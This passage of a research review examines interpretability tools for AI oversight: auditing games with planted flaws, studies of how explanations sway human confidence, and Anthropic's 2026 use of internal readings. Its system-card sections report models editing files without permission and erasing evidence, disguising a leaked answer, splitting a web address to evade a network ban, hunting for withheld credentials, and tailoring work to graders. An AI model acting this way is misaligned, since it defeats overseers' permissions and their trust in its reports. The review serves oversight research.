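Minder and colleagues instead treat it as a warning about the models. When every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always representing cakes, even when reading about something else. In support of this explanation, removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their special training documents, and two of the three models tested this way became better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated documents into the training greatly weakened the traces, although it sometimes made the model learn the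 false facts less well. When the training used equal amounts of special and unrelated documents, the agents no longer did better on average than naming the broad topic. The researchers found little or no trace of this kind after ordinary chat training.

This may partly explain why white-box tools did better on AuditBench's document-trained models. The other models were trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary, and the tools gave almost no help with those models. However, training on documents also made the flaws easier to find with black-box tools, so the traces can't explain the whole difference.

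Mixing unrelated data into training does not reliably make a flaw harder to identify, either. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two cases, easier in two, and about the same in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found a large effect even with small amounts of unrelated data. The results may differ because the two teams used different models and tools.

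Szablewski and colleagues' most realistic method was to build the quirk into data that the model's original developers had used in a late stage of training. Activation oracles identified the quirk in these models about 11% of the time, compared with an average of 41% across all the trained models. The researchers also trained a fresh model of a different type on conversations with a flawed one. It learned the quirk, but the oracles identified it only 16% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between methods, because repeating the training with the data in a different order barely changed the results. However, the researchers checked this for only one quirk.

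The tools also worked best when they could compare the flawed model with a version from before it acquired the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues point out that overseers of frontier models often have no suitable version to compare against, because a natural flaw may develop gradually or early in training.

These models were far smaller than the ones developers release, and a fondness for Italian food is not much like deception. As with the simple behaviours in CHIVE, more serious flaws may be easier to read. Researchers also rarely check how natural their flawed models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) checked earlier studies for five kinds of measurement, including general chat ability and how natural the activations were. It found only one for the 2025 game: how often the model showed the planted behaviour.

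Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend testing each tool on flaws planted in many different ways. Until researchers do this, an overseer should not treat a success rate from one auditing game as a tool's chance of catching a flaw in the model she is reviewing.

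## Do explanations raise confidence more than accuracy?

Most auditors in recent auditing games were AI agents, so the games provide little evidence about how confident a human overseer would feel after using the same tools. In related work, researchers have studied for years how people's judgement changes when an AI system explains its output. The most useful experiments measure accuracy, confidence and reliance (how often people follow the AI) separately, because one can change without the others. For example, anaesthetists felt more secure with pulse oximeters, even though the devices had no measurable effect on complications.

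The explanations in these experiments are mostly heatmaps over images, lists of the factors that most influenced a prediction, or short texts from a language model. They are much simpler than the tools an overseer would use, so the experiments are better evidence about people than about interpretability tools.

### Data scientists and misleading charts

In an early study, *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested data scientists, whose work resembles an overseer's. The researchers gave participants a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. They had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age. Participants could examine the model with charts from one of two widely used interpretability tools.

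Eleven data scientists did this in person. They noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and could not explain it, but accepted it because the chart showed it clearly.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Across both groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready. Fewer than 6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant.

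Everyone in the survey saw charts, so the survey can't show that the charts raised confidence. It does show that nonsensical explanations can make experts doubt a model without changing what they would do with it. Experience helped, since participants who had used machine learning for longer gave lower ratings for deployment. Confidence was also somewhat informative, because people who felt they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately.

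### Fraud analysts who became surer

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) measured both confidence and decisions in a real job, with three professional analysts who checked an online shop's orders for fraud. They could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. At first they saw only the details of each order. Later they also saw a model's risk score, and then an explanation that listed the six factors that most influenced the score.

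The researchers tested three explanation methods and two sham controls, which looked like explanations but carried no information about the score. One control listed factors chosen at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp. Analysts reviewed 500 orders in each condition.

The researchers judged the decisions by how much revenue the analysts' mistakes lost, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. They assumed that approving a fraudulent $100 order cost the shop $300, because it could attract more fraud and lead to penalties. They assumed that declining a legitimate $100 order cost only $80, because some customers would pay another way or come back later.

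| What analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time per order | How often they were "sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 12% |
| Details and risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 24% |
| Details, score and real explanation | 9.7% to 11.6% | 58 to 67 seconds | More than 10 points higher than with the score alone |
| Details, score and random explanation | 9.0% | 56 seconds | Similar to the score alone |
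| Details, score and irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 seconds | Similar to the score alone |

Real explanations made the analysts more confident but did not significantly change the revenue lost, and two of the three methods significantly slowed them down. Sham explanations did not have the same effect on confidence, so the analysts were responding to the content of the real explanations, not just their presence.

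The experiment had only three analysts, so this result may not hold for others. All three saw the conditions in the same order, and their confidence tended to rise as the experiment went on. This trend could account for some of the increase, but it doesn't explain why confidence fell with the sham explanations, which came last.

The same analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, who reported in 2021 that explanations significantly improved accuracy. In that experiment, half the orders were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice, and every mistake counted equally. The apparent benefit disappeared when Amarasinghe and colleagues used realistic orders and costs.

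### Real and random highlights

In a second experiment with a sham control, people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Some saw highlights on the words that had most influenced an AI's prediction, while others saw highlights on random words. In a reanalysis by Guo and colleagues, real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points compared with no explanation (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), and random highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10).

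The comparison with random highlights suggests that the information in the real ones accounted for only about 0.03 of the 0.10 gain. Without that comparison, it would have been natural to credit the whole gain to that information. But overlapping intervals do not prove that the two kinds of highlights were equally good. Treating the two estimates as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.08 for the difference, so the real highlights could have been slightly worse than the random ones or much better.

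Nobody knows why random highlights helped. They may have made people read more carefully or follow the AI more often. People also did poorly at this task without help, so they had plenty of room to improve. The reanalysis covers only accuracy, so it does not show whether either kind of highlight made people more confident.

### When the AI is wrong

Explanations might be most valuable when they expose an AI's mistake. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of patients with breathing failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw an AI's predictions with heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had influenced it, and the rest saw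 the predictions alone.

Participants were right about 73% of the time without AI, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also used deliberately biased models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones instead of lungs. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps did not help participants recover from this loss.

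The heatmaps contained the evidence needed, but participants had to recognise that an AI looking for pneumonia should not rely on bones. Some AI agents in the auditing games also had a good clue but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

A more recent trial compared several kinds of explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public whether moles in photographs were cancerous. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an AI, given either at the start or later, that judged ten of them correctly. Some people saw only the AI's prediction and its level of confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images, or a language model's written explanation of the prediction. The table shows how much each form of help changed people's accuracy, in percentage points.

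| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. This suggests that they mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. Text explanations came out ahead overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a less accurate AI, text explanations would therefore do more harm than good once it was right less than about 58% of the time:

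6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 0.58

Some interpretability tools, including the activation oracle that almost always reported complete confidence, fall well below that level, though the oracle's task had more than two possible answers.

When the AI was wrong, text explanations also made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. An overseer in this position would be less able to tell which of her verdicts to recheck.

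### Doctors whose confidence became more informative

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, with different results. The doctors had to name the skin condition in each photograph, which is much harder than deciding whether a mole is cancerous. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI's prediction alone raised this by about 26 points and text explanations raised it by about 18, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Confidence rose significantly only with heatmaps and text, by about three points out of 100. Explanations therefore raised confidence without making doctors more accurate than the prediction alone did.

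But the doctors' confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with text explanations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rise together perfectly. Even when the AI was wrong, confidence matched accuracy better with text than with the other forms of help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the doctors were wary of the text and so thought harder about their answers.

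This is the best evidence here that an explanation can improve an expert's judgement without improving her accuracy. An overseer whose confidence better indicated when she was right could order extra tests for the models she was least sure about. However, a correlation does not show whether people are too confident overall, because it would stay the same if a doctor became 20 points surer of every diagnosis. The comparison group also had no AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the explanation.

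The AI's wrong predictions had little effect on these doctors' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise. Medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, which supports this view. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. The clinicians in the X-ray study started at 73% accuracy, and a biased model misled them badly.

### Where explanations improved decisions

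Some experiments with specialists have found that explanations improve accuracy. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2).

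Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also changed some of its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without, so some radiologists may have done better because they had better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant benefit. But that analysis left out some of the cases where AI help made the most difference, and another that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

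The format of the explanations also affected how often radiologists repeated GPT-4's mistakes. A third group saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, these radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning. The two kinds of explanation were similar in length, so length probably doesn't explain the difference.

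The philosophers Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*) also defend explanations that only approximate how an AI reached its answer. They point out that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and people still find those reasons useful. They cite an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions when an AI also marked the areas that had influenced its answer. The radiologists became more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

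Critics object that AI explanations can encourage overconfidence and hide bias. Hatherley and colleagues answer that human explanations do this too, and see no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. That is a fair reply to anyone who wants to ban AI explanations, but it is less useful to an overseer, who needs to know whether an explanation will improve her decision.

Other experiments with experts found little benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when they also had heatmaps, but the increase after adding heatmaps could be due to chance.

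### Averages across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Guo and colleagues describe this as an analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, or separate comparisons. They came from 106 experiments in 74 papers. To compare different tasks, the researchers divided each difference in performance by the spread of the scores:

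effect size ≈ (average score in one group − average score in the other) ÷ standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people alone, with an average effect size of 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, with an average effect size of 0.23. AI explanations made no significant difference.

The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one set of experiments, people alone identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while people with the AI reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, while people with the AI reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. An overseer who cannot judge a model's internals without a tool may struggle to tell when the tool is wrong.

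In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on newer experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments with explanations. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed from the others in many other ways. Neither analysis covers confidence, so neither can show whether explanations raise it more than accuracy.

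### Why an explanation can reassure people

Xu and colleagues think that text persuades people partly because it is easy to follow. People have to work out for themselves what a heatmap means, but a written explanation connects details of the image to a conclusion and seems complete. Text can also change what people see. Someone who reads that a mole has an irregular border may then see an ambiguous border as irregular. NLAs and activation oracles also produce fluent text, so they may be more persuasive than a probe that gives only a score.

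People may also trust a tool because it seems to have done a lot of work, but the evidence for this is weaker. Some of the data scientists trusted their charts because the tools were popular, or because they had never seen a model displayed in such detail. In the fraud experiment, however, irrelevant explanations did not make the analysts more confident, even though they looked like the real ones and took about as long to read.

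People also accept explanations more easily when they can fit them to what they already believe. One data scientist saw that the model expected widowed people to earn more and decided this was correct because they had probably inherited money. An overseer who expects a model to be safe might explain away a worrying reading in the same way.

Already having an opinion can also protect people from bad explanations. Xu told MIT News that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas other people may use the explanation to form an opinion (Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*). This protection may be weaker if the AI answers first. The share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right was 19 points higher when they saw its prediction and a text explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they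 made their diagnosis first. The order made no significant difference to accuracy after everyone had seen the same information.

People can also become falsely confident when pieces of evidence match but are not independent. One data scientist in Kaur's study checked a suspicious pattern in the chart by comparing averages in the data. The averages matched the chart, and the data scientist gave the highest possible confidence rating. But both came from the same faulty data, so they would have matched whether or not the pattern was real.

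Counting the same evidence twice can nearly halve an overseer's estimate of risk. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe (odds of 1 to 4). She reads a transcript that looks harmless, and an unsafe model would produce such a transcript half as often as a safe one. The odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11%. An NLA then describes the same transcript as harmless. If this were independent evidence of the same strength, the odds would fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If the NLA has only repeated the text, the risk is still about 11%, and an overseer who treats the description as new evidence will wrongly put it at 6%.

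Experiments on activations suggest a realistic danger that explanations will raise overseers' confidence more than their accuracy, because tools that describe activations often recover the text the model has just read. Using several tools does not solve this if they all read the same activations, since they may repeat the same misleading information.

### From single predictions to whole models

In most of these experiments, people judged one patient, order or review at a time. Kaur and colleagues asked participants whether a whole model was ready for use, but that model was small and predicted income. No participants judged whether an advanced language model was safe to release. The experiments show that confidence can rise without better decisions, but they cannot show how often this happens to overseers.

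Overseers may be harder to mislead than the participants in these experiments. They usually have more time, can run further tests, and may know how often their tools are wrong. A reading of a model's activations could also give them information they can't get any other way, whereas the fraud analysts could already see most of the facts behind the explanations.

However, expertise seems to protect people mainly when they can check an explanation against something they already know. A doctor can re-examine a mole and compare it with others she has treated. Overseers have never seen a model's intentions directly, so even experts on language models may be in much the same position as a layperson reading an explanation of a mole, with little to check it against.

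## Have internal readings changed release decisions?

Anthropic publishes many readings of its models' internals, but in its accounts of two major releases in 2026, it does not attribute either release decision to a reading that indicated the model was safe or unsafe. The readings have had smaller effects, such as starting investigations, prompting some corrections in training and supporting judgements that a model's risk was low. This evidence comes from one company, and other developers may use the tools differently.

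Most of the evidence on whether internal readings have changed release decisions appears in system cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes these as technical reports on how developers build, test and deploy AI systems.

### From a chapter in a report to routine monitoring

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a section on the model's internals, which a commenter on *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment* counted as 26 of the 65 pages on alignment. Anthropic looked inside the model partly because the model often recognised tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that internal representations of "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training.

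By April 2026, Anthropic was also using such readings to monitor training, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying cases.

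Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Their *System Card* (2026) describes much wider monitoring, with probes running on every transcript for most of the later stage of training. A Claude-based investigator then used an NLA on the worrying transcripts to look for readings that did not match the model's stated reasoning.

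### Decisions about who could use a model

Anthropic based its decision not to offer Mythos Preview to the public on tests of what the model could do. The main reason was that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic instead gave access to a small number of partners for defensive work.

Interpretability played a part in an earlier decision on whether Anthropic's own staff could let the model act on their computers. For the first time, Anthropic delayed this use for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen checks. In one check, the team suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and looked for worse behaviour. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

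The checks missed the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only once staff were using the model. For example, the model searched a computer's memory for login details that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Anthropic explains that it had not tested enough long tasks, where such behaviour mostly occurs, and that the short deadline encouraged it to focus on blatant failures. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested could not solve this problem, because it cannot reveal behaviour that the test's tasks never prompt.

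Internal readings had a more direct role in the general release of Fable 5. A probe checks the model's activations in every conversation for signs of harmful cyber activity. If it finds any, a second model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. On most interfaces, a less capable model takes over blocked conversations. Anthropic says its new safeguards, including this one, made a general release safe.

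Here, an internal reading helps enforce the terms of a release. The reading concerns what users ask for and does not show whether the model has hidden goals. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. But that evidence covers the whole system and does not show how much the probe adds to a classifier that reads the text.

### Starting and interpreting investigations

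Some investigations began with an internal reading. In one training episode, a feature for "strategic manipulation" drew attention to Mythos Preview as it searched for files about how its task would be scored. In another, a probe meant to detect boredom flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 copied from a reference solution it had found in a project's history, though boredom had no obvious connection to the copying.

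Such leads are useful because nobody can read every training transcript. But Anthropic also had language models summarise several hundred thousand transcripts for each model and rate how concerning the behaviour was. The internal monitoring is valuable for finding leads if it catches problems that the summaries miss, but Anthropic's descriptions of it do not include a count of such problems.

In other cases, researchers used the readings to interpret behaviour that was at least partly visible in the transcript. The table gives four examples, the first two from Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview and the last two from its account of Mythos 5.

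| Incident | What the transcript showed | What the readings suggested | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview used a security flaw to edit files without permission, then erased the evidence | The model called its method "sneaky" but wrote that erasing the code would keep later file comparisons clean | Concealment, manipulation and "cleanup to avoid detection" | The model recognised that it was breaking a rule and hid what it had done |
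| Mythos Preview came across an answer it was not supposed to look up | It submitted the answer with a margin of error chosen to look "tight but not implausibly tight" | Nothing worrying during the search, then cheating and avoiding suspicion | It found the answer by accident but hid this deliberately |
| Mythos 5 tried to get round a ban on internet access | It split a web address into pieces, after writing that it would check whether the network was reachable | A trick to get past the filter | It knew that it was evading the restriction |
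| Mythos 5 abandoned a search that was meant to be exhaustive | It stopped after one step, with 2.43 million tokens left in its budget | A budget that had almost run out | A mistaken impression of its budget was part of the reason |

The readings added least in the second incident, because the model had written out its plan to avoid suspicion. They supported the view that the original search was innocent, but only because certain features stayed inactive, which is weak evidence.

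The internal readings added more information in the first incident, where the model had given a plausible excuse for erasing its code. They may have added the most in the fourth, since nothing the model wrote explained why it had stopped. Researchers could test the explanation the readings suggested by telling the model it had plenty of tokens left and checking whether it searched for longer. Anthropic does not describe such a test.

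Anthropic adjusted Mythos Preview's training several times in response to incidents like the first two, and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. But an overseer who had read only the transcripts would also have had good reason to change the training, because a model should not edit files without permission and erase the evidence, whatever its motive. Anthropic does not report a specific response to either of the Mythos 5 incidents.

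### Correcting training

Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems found through internal monitoring. It never rewarded or penalised a model directly for its internal readings. In the clearest published example, developers used a reading to trace Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language to mismatched data, which they could fix.

An episode from Mythos Preview's training shows how monitoring might reveal a fault that checking the outcome alone might miss. The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. As it considered doing this, a feature for guilt over wrongdoing became active. The result was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions even when it internally represented doing so as wrong.

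A larger finding led to no change. When researchers applied an NLA to coding tasks from the training of a version of Mythos 5, its descriptions often mentioned that someone would grade the work, which the model almost never wrote down. Most of these descriptions only noted that a grader existed, but some suggested that the model was tailoring its work to the grader. A monitor that checked the model's written reasoning for related signs flagged far fewer episodes.

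The researchers then suppressed the model's representations of being graded. The model wrote fewer statements about how carefully it was following instructions and earned less reward on the same tasks. This is good evidence that awareness of the grader affected how the model presented its work. But the effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic made no training changes in direct response to concerns about them.

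Leaving the training alone may have been the right choice. But without the readings, Anthropic would have known less about the problem and would probably have made the same choice. If so, the readings had no value for that decision, though they could still help researchers design later training.

Other corrections depended on simpler evidence. Some kinds of misbehaviour became more common during Mythos Preview's training, and Anthropic's researchers struggled to trace the change to particular internal representations. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for key phrases and commands, much as auditors in the 2025 auditing game found incriminating documents.

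*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an independent commentary on a later release, describes a more extensive correction. Some training tasks had rewarded the model for guessing login details, and the behavior had spread. After noticing this and related problems, Anthropic audited all the computer-use tasks in its training mix. Around half either encouraged cheating or made it possible, so the company temporarily removed them from future training.

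### Supporting a judgement about risk

Anthropic has also used interpretability to judge how far it can trust its behavioural tests. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, suppressing that recognition should make it behave worse. As with Sonnet 4.5, researchers subtract a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations:

steered activation = original activation − strength × direction

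The researchers scaled the directions so that a strength of 1 is about the size of a typical activation in the middle layer. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 for Mythos Preview and, according to its later review, 0.01 for Mythos 5. Adding any direction to a model's activations might disrupt the model, so the researchers also tried unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving.

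Suppressing awareness in Mythos Preview moderately increased misbehaviour, especially cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Even with its awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without steering. No transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception.

The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. Researchers tried three directions on 200 scenarios, which they chose partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. One direction came from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. Subtracting it made the model mention tests less often and misbehave more. Some unrelated directions affected misbehaviour by a comparable amount, so the steering itself may have caused part of this increase. Another direction, which contrasted a test with an ordinary conversation, had no clear effect on either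 measure, but this is not very reassuring because the model may have remained just as aware of the test.

Anthropic concluded that the model's awareness of being tested was unlikely to be hiding egregious misbehaviour in the kinds of situation it had examined. It based this partly on the steering results. Staff had also seen few new problems while using the model, and some tests used real company code that the model found hard to distinguish from ordinary work. Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

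A steering experiment can produce a result that is harder to ignore than many readings. If Mythos 5 had started sabotaging its tasks once researchers suppressed its awareness, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to delay the release. But Anthropic does not specify in its account how much worse the behaviour would have had to become to justify a delay.

Anthropic's judgement about how often Mythos Preview suspected a test has the same weakness. Internal readings suggested that the model suspected a test without saying so in about 29% of conversations in the main behavioural tests. Anthropic considered this rate "low enough" that it still understood the model reasonably fully. It had not applied the method to earlier models, so it had no past rate for comparison, and did not say what rate would have been too high.

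The figure also depends on what researchers count. Spoken or unspoken awareness appeared in 7.6% of the model's turns, but most investigations, which could include many conversations, contained some unspoken awareness. The rate was about 0.3% of turns in real coding sessions. An overseer could therefore find the same readings reassuring or alarming, depending on which figure she saw.

For Mythos 5, measured test awareness also depended on the tool. Anthropic built some tests from real coding sessions to make them more realistic. Awareness scores from probes were about the same for these tests as for real use, but scores from the NLA were markedly higher for the tests. So were the model's own estimates when researchers asked it afterwards how likely it was that the session had been a test. Anthropic suggests that the methods may measure different kinds of awareness, or that some may be noisy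 or biased. An overseer deciding whether the tests were realistic enough would not know which result to trust.

### Reassuring readers

Internal readings could also make a safety review more persuasive without affecting any decision, though there are some signs against this. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic supported its statement about the model's alignment with an automated assessment of behaviour. Many of the published readings are also unflattering. For example, an NLA suggested that Mythos 5 knew it was inventing a description of an image it could not see. A company that wanted only to reassure readers would have little reason to publish this.

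The summaries can still give readers more confidence than the methods justify. In April, Anthropic warned that its descriptions of activations might include invented details, but regarded repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the model represented it. By June it was more cautious, warning that NLA descriptions alone show only that a model associates a concept with its situation, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Yet the June review's executive summary cites interpretability as evidence that Mythos 5 "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it behaves recklessly, and omits this warning.

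### Claims about what a model believed

*Would this change your answer?*, a paper mostly by Anthropic researchers, points out that most case studies of these tools in system cards include no comparison with someone who read only the transcript, so readers generally cannot tell how much of the evidence came from the tools. The paper suggests separating what the transcript shows from what only the tools revealed, but adds that a reading that confirms the transcript can also be useful.

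One of their examples, a claim about beliefs that implies an untested cause, appears to come from an incident with Mythos Preview. A safety filter stopped the model from adding a setting that would bypass permission checks. The model agreed the filter was right but tried to arrange for the user to add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active as it did so, while written descriptions of its activations suggested it considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model knew it was getting round a check but did not think this was wrong.

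That conclusion is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the workaround was wrong. Researchers could investigate this by stating in the prompt that the workaround is forbidden, without changing anything else that might affect the model's choice. In its summary of the review, Anthropic lists what appears to be the same incident as an example of the model covering its tracks, and cites internal readings as evidence that the model knew its actions were deceptive. Readers could therefore see an honest misunderstanding or a deliberate deception, depending on which part of the review they read.

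Even a correct reading of what a model recognises may not explain its behaviour. Mythos Preview had a feature for unsafe and risky code that was active while it searched for login details. The model often refused to continue when researchers strengthened this feature, but weakening it also made the model stop considering the risky method and try ordinary ones. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misbehaviour more common. An overseer who saw only that the feature was active could not tell whether it was making misbehaviour more or less likely.

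Readings can also mislead because developers often take them after a model has acted. The researchers warn that a representation of past deception may be very different from an intention to deceive.

They still value the tools because they consider them the only source of evidence about some internal states. They add that investigators often focus on unusually specific or surprising readings, which may be more informative than the average reading in their own experiment. This is plausible, but an invented detail can also be specific and surprising. Investigators who publish the most striking of thousands of descriptions may therefore select some of the tool's errors along with its best results.

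### What the public record leaves out

To tell whether a reading changed a decision, we would need to know what the same people would have decided without it. The Mythos 5 review combined internal readings with behavioural tests, training transcripts, reports from staff and work by outside testers. Anthropic published its conclusions from all this evidence together, but did not publish a provisional verdict from before anyone had looked at the readings.

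The record could also understate the tools' value. Before publishing the Mythos 5 review, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it to check a near-final draft. It judged the draft fair but noted that the draft left out some problems that staff had found and dealt with during development. If a reading led researchers to fix a problem early, the final model might show no trace of it and the published review might not mention it.

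Anthropic also ran many of its internal analyses on earlier versions of the models. Those readings may have improved training long before the release decision, even if behavioural tests of the finished model would have been enough to approve it. But staff might have found the same problems by reading transcripts. Even if a developer announced that it had delayed a release because of an alarming internal reading, outsiders could not tell whether ordinary testing would have led to the same delay a few days later.

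## How a trial of decision value could be run

A randomised trial could show what overseers decide with and without an internal reading, if they judged models whose flaws the researchers already knew.

Medicine has a design for this, the test-treatment trial. Researchers assign patients at random to one test or another, doctors treat them according to the results, and the researchers compare how the patients do. *Test-treatment RCTs are susceptible to bias* points out that such a trial compares whole courses of testing and treatment, not tests alone. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* repeats a strict rule that doctors should not routinely use a test that fails to improve patients' health, however accurate it is. A trial of interpretability tools could combine this design with auditing games, which supply models with known flaws, and with the sham controls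 used in studies of explanations.

### Three groups of overseers

Researchers would first prepare a set of models, choosing at random which ones to plant flaws in and giving the others a similar amount of harmless training. They would tell overseers the odds that a model was flawed, such as 50%, because otherwise the overseers' stated probabilities would depend partly on a guess about how common flaws were. Including sound models would let the researchers count false alarms, which AuditBench could not do.

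The researchers would then randomly assign overseers to three groups. All three would receive ordinary evidence, meaning transcripts, test results and the chance to question the model. The first group would receive nothing else, the second would also have the interpretability tool, and the third would also have a sham version of it.

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Tool against ordinary evidence | The whole effect of having the tool, including any reassurance or distraction |
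| Tool against sham | The effect of information that only the real readings contain |
| Sham against ordinary evidence | The effect of having output that looks informative |

The comparison between the sham and ordinary evidence is the hardest to interpret. Tanboga (2026), in *Sham-controlled trials in cardiovascular medicine*, warns that a similar comparison in medicine mixes the effects of expectations, extra attention and changes in other care. These factors can also interact with the real treatment, so researchers cannot subtract a fixed "placebo" share from its effect.

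All three groups need the same amount of time. If overseers with the tool had an extra hour, that hour might be why they did better. In AuditBench, every agent had to stop investigating after writing 25,000 tokens, whichever tools it had. Running a tool also costs money, so the group with ordinary evidence should be able to spend the same amount on more behavioural tests.

Researchers should also decide beforehand how overseers may use a tool's reading, for instance whether an alarming one justifies holding a model back or only investigating it. Dinnes, Ferrante di Ruffano and colleagues (2013) argue in *How well documented are testing strategies and outcome measurement methods* that trials of medical tests need such rules, because without them nobody can tell how a change of test led to a change in results.

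### Making the sham convincing

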